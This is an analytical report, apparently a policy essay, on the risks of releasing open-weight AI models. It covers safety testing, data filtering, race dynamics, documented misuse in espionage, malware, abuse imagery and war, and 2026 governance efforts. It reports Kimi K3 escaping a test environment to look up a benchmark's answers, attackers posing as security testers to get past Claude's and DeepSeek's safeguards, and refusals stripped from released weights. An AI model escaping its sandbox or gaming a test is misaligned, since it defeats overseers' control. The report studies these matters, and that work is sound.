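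A stronger model sped up the work further. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April after Anthropic gave it early access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Defenders without access to the best closed models don't get this head start, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both limited their strongest cyber tools to selected partners.

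The four-month gap between open and closed models is also too short for many defenders. It could be long enough for browsers, which can update overnight, but a hospital may depend on old equipment that it cannot easily replace. The gap could be far too short to prepare for a pandemic, since developing and distributing a vaccine can take years.

### Attempts to make release safer

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for harmful purposes before publishing it. OpenAI tried to make the model as capable as possible at biological tasks and hacking challenges. The retrained version still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its threshold for high capability in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than the open-weight models then available,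 but it did not substantially advance what they could do.

This is much more informative than testing a model with its refusals in place, because the refusals will not last. According to Transformer, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. But the tests covered only the attacks OpenAI thought of, using the tools it had in 2025, and people can later combine the same weights with better tools. OpenAI's care also did not set a standard for other developers, since DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

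A developer can also try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. That was more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards, added after the main training, could withstand. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

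These results are encouraging for such a cheap method, but the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. A much larger model may work out some of the missing knowledge from the rest of its training data. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example by a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who do not know what to look for.

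Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of a model than biology, because a programmer who can find and repair flaws knows much of what an attacker needs. Moonshot tried to filter it out of Kimi K3.1 Pro after Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on Moonshot's test of attacks on real software flaws from 90.5% to 81%. That doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

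DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts left Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly below a model that attackers could use instead. By this measure, Moonshot's release added little risk, but its restraint also achieved little while DeepSeek did not do the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro is still a strong hacking tool. AISI found that it was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks.

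In August 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find such flaws. It postponed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks could help a few well-staffed companies, but GLM-5.3 could still produce attacks in Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox, which took place after the delay.

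A longer delay with wider access for defenders would probably do more good. But the developer would lose more, because a model already three months behind the frontier becomes much less appealing if its release is delayed by another three months.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

The open letter that followed the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 responded to possible restrictions on open models. Axios reported that the Trump administration had considered action against them, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American research through distillation.

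Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the first published copy of the letter, is dated 24 July and has 25 signatories, among them Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft's later copy has well over a hundred more, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. On safety, they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "a small number of single points of failure". With open weights, many researchers can look for and repair weaknesses.

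Some evidence supports this. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But the letter relies on a comparison with open-source software that is weaker than it looks. When someone finds a flaw in such software, the maintainers publish a fix, and honest users install it. If someone finds that a published AI model can help with an attack, the developer can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one.

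Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic within days. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He also thought a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not address the real dangers, because an authoritarian government could give its strongest model to its army without publishing it, and criminals would ignore the ban.

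Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests only for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He also called for tighter controls on China's access to chips and for action against large-scale distillation. He wrote that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. He thought this was possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

Such a rule could still amount to a ban on the most capable open models. If it requires models with dangerous abilities to keep their safeguards even after someone retrains them, perhaps no current developer could comply. Astral Codex Ten called Amodei's statement ambiguous for a related reason. Amodei supports open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

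A ban on Chinese models alone would do little to prevent misuse, because an American open-weight model helps an attacker as much as an equally capable Chinese one. By Raschka's figures, companies that had to switch to the best American open model would also fall back about three months.

Most of those involved would profit from the policy they support.

| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
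| Nvidia | Against restrictions on open weights | Sells the chips on which people train and run AI models, whoever makes them |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Against restrictions | Rent out the servers on which customers run open models |
| Hugging Face | Against restrictions | Hosts open models on its platform |
| Start-ups such as Perplexity and Replit | Against restrictions | Need cheap models and a choice of suppliers |
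| Google and OpenAI | Signed the letter | Earn most from closed models, but also publish open ones |
| Anthropic | Against a ban, for mandatory tests | Sells closed models, which cheaper open ones undercut |

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI still depended on the closed business model, although by signing the letter they left Anthropic to defend it alone. Their signatures are therefore slightly stronger evidence of conviction than Nvidia's, though the two companies also gave up nothing by signing. Amodei wrote that a ban would protect American companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal. The measures he does favour would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

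People with less at stake also disagree. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He argued that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The three researchers from the Centre for Future Generations who wrote for Transformer want stricter conditions for more capable models, so that the most dangerous weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes.

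On the other side, Kapoor and colleagues emphasise that open models spread the power to decide what AI may do, help science and make the technology easier for outsiders to examine. An Astral Codex Ten essay, which is neutral about restrictions, argues that open weights are the only way an AI system can truly belong to its user. It also expresses less concern about open models escaping human control, because closed models are about six months ahead and could help people prepare. This holds only if the closed models are themselves under control, and the essay acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to ensure that.

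Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different dangers. The letter's signatories write mostly about software, where defenders with good models can repair flaws quickly. Amodei's main example is a virus, against which defenders have no similarly quick repair. Both could be right, in which case a rule for biological abilities should be stricter than one for hacking. The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly does not cover open models so far.

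### Whether openness slows the race

The July letter lists stronger competition among the benefits of open weights. In most of the race models, stronger competition makes developers cut corners. But openness could also give developers less reason to hurry, because they gain less from making a discovery first if every rival will have it the next day.

This argument is clearest in Gan's model. In the ordinary race, N developers keep their findings to themselves and compete for the prize, and each bears only 1/N of the hazard it adds.

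Now suppose that all N developers immediately publish every finding about capabilities. They then work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead. The contest disappears, because each developer has a one-in-N chance of the prize however much research it does.

The hazard externality disappears too. If one developer increases its research share by a small amount dx, the average across the industry rises by dx/N. This adds H′dx/N to the total hazard, where H′ is the rate at which hazard rises with research. It also brings everyone's arrival forward by τdx/N months, where τ is the number of months saved per unit of research, and each month is worth the discount rate r to the developer. The developer gains nothing by speeding up once H′dx/N is as large as rτdx/N. The term dx/N cancels, and since V, the hazard that a month's delay removes, is H′/τ, the condition for accepting a delay is

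V ≥ r

which is the same as under a common rule. With three developers, the average research share falls from 50% to 0.06%.

Real releases are very different from this ideal. They come after a delay, during which the developer has a head start. In Gan's baseline, a four-month lead multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize against a rival by about 1.35. Developers also keep some research private, and any private discovery gives them a reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals can use published findings without publishing their own, but Gan's model does not include this possibility.

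An open-weight model also reveals less than Gan's argument requires. Its developer usually withholds the training data and code, so rivals can use the model without learning exactly how to produce the next one. The leading developers mostly publish older or smaller models, while their strongest competitors publish models that are a few months behind. Those competitors' releases may shorten the time in which a leader can charge high prices, making the lead less valuable, but they may also push the leader to release its next model sooner. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

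In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial at first, because more people could use and improve AI, but he was less hopeful about the long run. He thought that sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could leave competitors closer together as someone neared very advanced AI. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that caused a delay. He also noted that whether openness is desirable depends on whom one wants to benefit, because faster progress matters a great deal to people alive now, while future generations depend more on the transition to advanced AI going well.

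*Racing to the Precipice* makes the same point in numbers. When every team knows the others' capabilities and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the leader cannot choose a safety level higher than its lead. If its lead is 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%. If it shares enough to halve the lead, the chance rises to 70%.

The two models give different results because a team in *Racing to the Precipice* can win by cutting corners when its rivals are close, whereas in Gan's ideal case no amount of effort produces a lead. Together, they suggest that sharing half of one's findings could be more dangerous than sharing all or none. Current open releases fall between these extremes.

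Bostrom's concern applies less today because training a frontier model takes so much computing power. Astral Codex Ten says that people who objected in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to be open expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak. Anyone with a copy could then have run a frontier laboratory. Now most people who download a model can use it but cannot afford to train a better one. Openness therefore adds fewer serious competitors than the critics feared, though it still helps a rival government or company that has the chips.

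Bostrom thought that openness about safety methods was probably good in both the short and the long run, and Gan's figures support this. If shared findings made safety research 25% more productive and developers kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing developers would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%. The added speed would cancel about a quarter of the improvement, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

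## How released models have been used for attacks, abuse and war

Spies, criminals, sex offenders and armies have all used open-weight models. Many have also used closed models for the same purposes, and some could have managed without either, so this use alone does not show that open release gave them abilities they would otherwise have lacked. Openness has made the clearest difference to child sexual abuse imagery. It has also made hacking cheaper and harder to stop, though hackers still mostly use familiar methods. No publicly known biological attack has involved an open-weight model.

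How much a release mattered depends partly on how the user ran the model. No company can cut off people who run the weights on their own computers. But many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them, much as they would use a closed model, and that company can see their requests and block their accounts. Reports of misuse often omit how the model was run.

### Armies and arms makers

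The best-documented military case involves Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, describes a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers had adapted Llama 2 13B into ChatBIT, a tool meant to process intelligence and support decisions during operations. They wrote that it outperformed some models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether ChatBIT had been put into service.

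Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do. Its creators had adapted it with only 100,000 military dialogues, and Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, questioned whether so little data could have added much. Meta had reason to play the case down, but the figure comes from ChatBIT's creators. Other Chinese papers described using Llama for electronic warfare training and for police work.

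Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them on people who had downloaded the weights. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, contrasted this with closed models such as GPT-4, whose developers control access. A closed American model would not have suited the Chinese army, because the developer could have refused it as a customer and the army would have hesitated to send its secrets to a foreign company's servers. But the army could have used an open Chinese model instead of Meta's, since Alibaba and DeepSeek had both published models stronger than Llama 2 13B before the ChatBIT paper appeared.

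Chinese forces have since turned to those suppliers. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen Chinese army tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI. Tenders show what an army wants to buy, which may differ from what it uses in combat. DeepSeek's decision to publish its models probably made little difference, because the Chinese government could have obtained a domestic company's models anyway.

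Three days after the Reuters report on ChatBIT, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama despite its general ban on military use. Developers of closed models also supply these customers, as OpenAI does under its contract for classified systems. The main difference is that the developer of an open model cannot enforce conditions on its use. Anthropic could try to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons because the Pentagon needed its cooperation, but an army with its own copy of an open model can use it without the developer's cooperation.

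### Malware that calls a model

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found emails to government officials that carried a new program for stealing information. The program, LameHug, sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. CERT-UA linked LameHug with only moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a reference catalogue of hacking methods, calls it the first known malware to build a language model into an attack in this way.

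The model probably added little. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reports that analysts at IBM thought the technique might let attackers change tactics without sending new software and make the malware harder to detect. But CERT-UA found that the descriptions were fixed in advance, so the attackers already knew what they wanted the program to do, and people with their experience could have written the commands themselves.

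LameHug also reached Qwen through a service run by Hugging Face (The Hacker News, 2025). Hugging Face could have blocked the account, just as the developer of a closed model could. The attackers could probably have used a closed model too, since each request on its own would have looked like an ordinary programming question.

PromptLock attracted more attention a few weeks later, but it turned out not to be an attack. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the "first known AI-powered ransomware", software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. According to ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware*, PromptLock ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the local machine. OpenAI had released that model earlier the same month, so criminals seemed to have turned it into a weapon almost immediately.

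Two days later ESET learned that the program was a research prototype by doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues at New York University, according to the university's own account, NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The team had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site where security companies examine suspicious files, without clearly marking it as academic work. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported that it did not work outside the laboratory.

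ESET had described the code correctly but wrongly inferred that criminals had written it. Nobody had found a victim. PromptLock still appears in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, with a note that it caused no actual harm (OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025)). Counting such entries would overstate how often people misuse open models. The prototype does show that a model small enough to run on a good personal computer could already do much of the work of a ransomware attack, with no company able to notice.

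### Chatbots sold to criminals

Some criminals sell access to chatbots that answer questions ordinary ones refuse. WormGPT, which appeared on a hacking forum in 2023, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that was much weaker than ChatGPT. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer services that used the WormGPT name. One ran on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral. The other passed its customers' questions to xAI's closed model Grok, along with instructions meant to get around Grok's safeguards.

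So sellers could build much the same product on either kind of model. If they used an open model, they didn't risk losing the service when a developer noticed. Closed models were more capable and spared sellers the cost of running them. Little reliable information exists on how many crimes these chatbots have helped with. Sellers exaggerate what they offer, and some customers may have paid for answers they could have found with a search engine.

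### ARTEX and the attacks of 2026

The strongest evidence that released software has helped attackers comes from the second half of 2026. In July, a developer published ARTEX, an open-source program that directs a team of AI agents through a simulated break-in so that organisations can test their defences. ARTEX contains no model, but users can connect it to almost any.

Criminals and state-backed hackers have used ARTEX since at least August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another campaign, hackers broke into the backup service of ConnectWise, a supplier of software for managing computer systems, and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts. Microsoft attributed this campaign to a group aligned with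 the Chinese state, and found that the hackers sometimes gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

The attacks on South Korean banks relied mainly on DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in supporting roles, as Vehent (2026) explains in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*. That title slightly overstates the case, because the attacker also used a closed model alongside the open ones. The security company CrowdStrike recovered files from the attackers' own servers and found that the suspect had used Claude Code, Anthropic's closed programming tool (AsiaOne, *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks*, 2026). *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) also reports that Claude helped with the breaches.

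On 29 October, CrowdStrike described a larger campaign in which a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within eleven days. The targets included foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed break-ins and subsequent activity at nine of the organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the news site BleepingComputer's article about it cited confirmation from a government or a victim. CrowdStrike did recover transcripts of the agents' work from a server the attackers had left exposed. These are good evidence of what the attackers did but weaker evidence of who they were.

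Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, so it did not need AI to spy. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), a German account, reports that CrowdStrike thought the group was using ARTEX to break into more places faster and had not taken on a new mission. The summary of CrowdStrike's report, *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), mentions "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM". The word "commercial" suggests that the group may have paid for DeepSeek as a service instead of running the weights itself, in which case DeepSeek could have cut off its access.

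The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were by far the most common in the ARTEX systems attackers controlled. It attributed this to the models' capability, their fairly low price, and their lack of guardrails when the user described the work as security testing. Only the price and the lack of guardrails have much to do with openness. Published weights tend to lower prices because any company can compete to run them. But a closed developer could also sell a cheap model with weak safeguards, and DeepSeek could have trained its open model to refuse more often, though someone could then have removed the refusals.

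### Faster attacks by familiar methods

Security agencies agree that the attacks of 2026 were fast but not very original. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in November that attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses, and that the agents used tools already available to typical attackers. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers could now work quickly, persistently and at low cost, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Vehent says the South Korean attackers entered through a kind of flaw that security engineers have been reporting for twenty years.

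Greater speed can still cause much more harm. Suppose a group has time to try ten targets a month and succeeds with 5% of them. If agents let it try 200 at the same success rate, the number of victims rises from one every two months to ten a month, although the attacks are no more sophisticated. The agents may even be clumsier than a person. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that, according to Google's analysts, attackers using agents "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

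Google also found the first operation it had seen in which AI turned newly published software fixes into working attacks and launched them with no person involved. The system was connected to several frontier models and to models running on the attackers' own machines. Google counted 22 attacks in August on flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. That count does not separate open models from closed ones, or AI from human effort. Disclosures of flaws also nearly doubled between January and August, probably in part because defenders are using AI to find and fix them.

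In April 2026, some commentators warned that it would be a disaster if criminals obtained a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. The newsletter writer Nathan Lambert later argued that GLM-5.3 had reached that level, yet more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert (2026) returned to this argument a few weeks later, in a 30 October post titled *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

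A wave of serious security flaws had come to light in between. Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for what was coming. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, for example, an attacker would also have had to get people to visit a malicious website. The ARTEX attacks count against the most relaxed reading of his argument, though they fall well short of a collapse of public infrastructure. A month is also a short time to judge a model that people can use for years.

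### Attackers who used closed models

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations and succeeded against a few. The group pretended to be running legitimate security tests, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work. The operation closely resembled the ARTEX campaigns a year later, but Claude's weights are not public, so attackers did not need open weights to automate most of an intrusion.

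Criminals had already used closed models that August. Infosecurity Magazine describes three cases that Anthropic reported. An extortionist used Claude to make tactical decisions and write ransom demands, North Koreans used it to get remote jobs under false identities, and another criminal used it to develop several versions of ransomware. PromptLock, which became known the same month, drew attention to an open model, but the extortion with Claude had real victims.

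Anthropic was able to respond, however, by banning the spies' accounts and warning the organisations they had attacked. Vehent lists similar interventions. Microsoft and OpenAI disabled the accounts of five state-affiliated groups in February 2024, and by October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted more than forty malicious networks. These measures came after the misuse had begun, and a banned user may return under another name, but they slow attackers down and can alert victims who would otherwise not have noticed the attack.

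A developer may have no account to ban when attackers use an open-weight model. According to Vehent, Google has seen a China-linked group run open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. The models ran on the victims' computers, so the group's requests never reached a developer. The group could not have used a closed model this way unless someone had stolen its weights.

Attackers can also get round the controls on closed models by stealing access to them. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that in November 2026 Amazon described Chinese-linked groups that stole large numbers of the keys that paying customers use to access AI models. The groups used the stolen keys to pay for AI that searched for more keys. A developer that spots the misuse can cancel a key, but the account belongs to an innocent customer, and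 the thieves can switch to another stolen key.

Such access is valuable because the best closed models remain better at hacking than open ones. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in December two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network that Britain's AI Security Institute had hardened without planting a route for an attacker to find. A stolen key to such a model would be more useful against well-defended targets than a free copy of a weaker one.

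Known cases probably understate the misuse of open models compared with closed ones. Closed developers watch their customers and publish some of what they find, but investigators usually learn which open model an attacker used only if the attacker makes a mistake. In the South Korean case, the Vapor Panda campaign and Google's example of automated attacks, investigators found out from the attackers' servers, at least two of which the attackers had left exposed. More careful groups may be using open models without anyone knowing.

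ARTEX shows how little a developer can do once software is public. Its author, who said it was meant for authorised testing, removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Other people had already copied and modified it, and by early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the internet. Some of these surely belonged to legitimate testers.

### Sexual abuse imagery

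The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026)). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Analysts placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI (Jacques's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (2026)).

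These totals measure what the IWF found, which may differ a lot from what offenders made. If the charity counted both years the same way, its figures imply that still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600 while videos rose sharply. Offenders may have switched from images to videos, but the IWF says its numbers also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Reports to the IWF that contained such material rose faster than its total count, from 193 to 491 (IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026)).

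Open models have played a large part in the spread of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) links the increase in videos to open-source video models, which became much more widely available in 2025. In 2023 it had already described offenders downloading open image models and using them offline, where nobody could detect what they were doing. Offenders can also adapt an open model using photographs of real abuse, which harms the children in those photographs again (IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026)).

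A closed service would rarely work for this purpose, because its developer can refuse the request, record it and report the user to the police. The developer also would not knowingly let anyone adapt the model with illegal photographs. Unlike an espionage group, most offenders could not have produced realistic videos by other means. A finished image seldom reveals which open model an offender used.

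Closed models can do great damage too when their developers neglect safeguards. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, and that around 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Ease of use probably mattered more than openness, because people could type a request on a site they already visited. But because the model was closed, X could restrict the feature when the scandal broke.

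A European Union ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, the National Law Review explained in July. It should work best against companies that advertise such apps or offer them through an app store, and will be much harder to enforce against someone who runs a downloaded model at home. The ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

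### Biological weapons

The evidence about biological weapons comes from tests. *Beyond the Binary* noted in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. It cited broad agreement among experts that future models would very likely help motivated people of average expertise with tasks such as creating new pathogens.

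OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is still the most thorough public test of an open model. It showed little added danger. Developers have since released much stronger open models, but few have published comparable results, so outsiders know less about the dangers of these models.

High scores on written questions may also be a poor guide to what a person can do in a laboratory. In 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks related to working with viruses. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants used leading closed models from mid-2025, which were weaker than today's best open ones, so the result may already be out of date.

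The lack of attacks is only slightly reassuring, because biological attacks were already so rare. Suppose one would normally happen every twenty years, and that open models doubled the rate from the middle of 2025. The chance of seeing no attack by the end of 2026 would then be 86%, compared with 93% if the models had made no difference. A year and a half without an attack is therefore hardly evidence for one possibility over the other, so policy has to rest mainly on tests.

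### Whether a closed model would have served

| Case | Model | Who established it | Would a closed model have served? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, 2024 | Llama 2 13B | The researchers' own paper | Not an American one, but other open models would have |
| LameHug, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder, through Hugging Face | CERT-UA | Probably |
| South Korean banks, 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also Claude Code | CrowdStrike | Partly, since the attacker also used one |
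| Vapor Panda, 2026 | DeepSeek and another commercial model | CrowdStrike | Probably, with a greater risk of losing access |
| Models running inside victims' systems | Open-weight models | Google | No |
| Child abuse videos, 2025 | Open-source video models | IWF | Rarely |

Open release made a clear difference to users who needed to alter a model or hide their activity from its developer. Offenders who make abuse imagery need to do both, and they had few alternatives. Hackers mostly gained a cheaper and more reliable source of help they could also get by deceiving a closed model or stealing access to one. Open release mattered least to governments with their own AI industries.

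The biggest gap in the evidence on cyberattacks is how attackers accessed the models they used. If most of those who chose DeepSeek paid for its service, better monitoring by DeepSeek and other hosting companies could stop many of them, even though the weights are public, but monitoring would achieve little if they ran the weights themselves. Investigators who recover an attacker's files could often tell which method was used, because a program's settings show where it sent its requests. If they regularly published these findings, governments would know whether to focus on the companies that host models or on the decision to release them.

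## Ways to make decisions about AI jointly

Nobody can recall a published model, so people who want a say in its release need it before publication. Similarly, people who want a say in training a model that its developer may fail to control need it before training starts. Proposals for giving others a say range from promises among companies to binding decisions by randomly chosen members of the public. Most of what companies and governments agreed in 2026 is at the weak end, and a developer that disliked the result could still go ahead.

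### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

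The companies promised four layers of control over frontier models. Internal controls would monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator would check them again. An independent committee of the company's board would receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

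They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord creates no new legal duties, and Trump said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the document "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

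Audits could still help. An auditor who had found in June that OpenAI was running tests without monitoring might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But whether auditors find such problems depends on who they are, and Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. One developer could hire a demanding evaluator while another hired the firm that had helped design its controls, and both would have kept their promise. A developer could also agree on a narrow audit scope that left out the worst risks.

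Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial ties and independent review of their work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so strict qualifications could keep out some of its competitors. Still, commercial pressure on auditors is a real problem. Vehicle inspectors in Chile became more lenient when drivers could take their cars elsewhere, and an auditor chosen and paid by the developer is in a similar position. A public body could remove much of this pressure by assigning the auditors and paying them from a levy on the industry.

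Gan objects instead that the accord leaves each developer free to decide how much computing power to spend on capability research, so in his race model each still gains as much as before from speeding up. Better audits could make each month of development less dangerous, but they would not make development take longer.

The AI Futures Project's worked example, on which Gan based his scenario, includes a stronger system. Outside assessors estimate the risk that each company creates, and the government caps it. In the example, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, but both percentages are forecasters' judgements, so they are poor evidence that a cap would work that well. Gan represents the cap as a 12-month pause in capability research, during which safety research continues. The accord also requires outside assessors, but no assessor's finding obliges a company to wait.

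The accord also leaves out several important developers. No Chinese company signed it, and neither did Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in early December.

### A speed limit

Two months before the accord, employees of the leading companies had asked for help with the subject it leaves out. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories, warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them. It said each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

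The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down together if they later decided to, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Such knowledge could be valuable in the kind of race that RAND's researchers call a coordination game, where each side would hold back if it expected the other to do so. But signing required little of the employees and did not commit their employers to anything.

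In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for developers to slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The heads of OpenAI and xAI responded favourably. On 30 November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger depends on how people build AI, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The accord relies on developers being willing to act, whereas Amodei's principles would require them to.

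Under Amodei's proposals, frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in their offices. The government could block training that was too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

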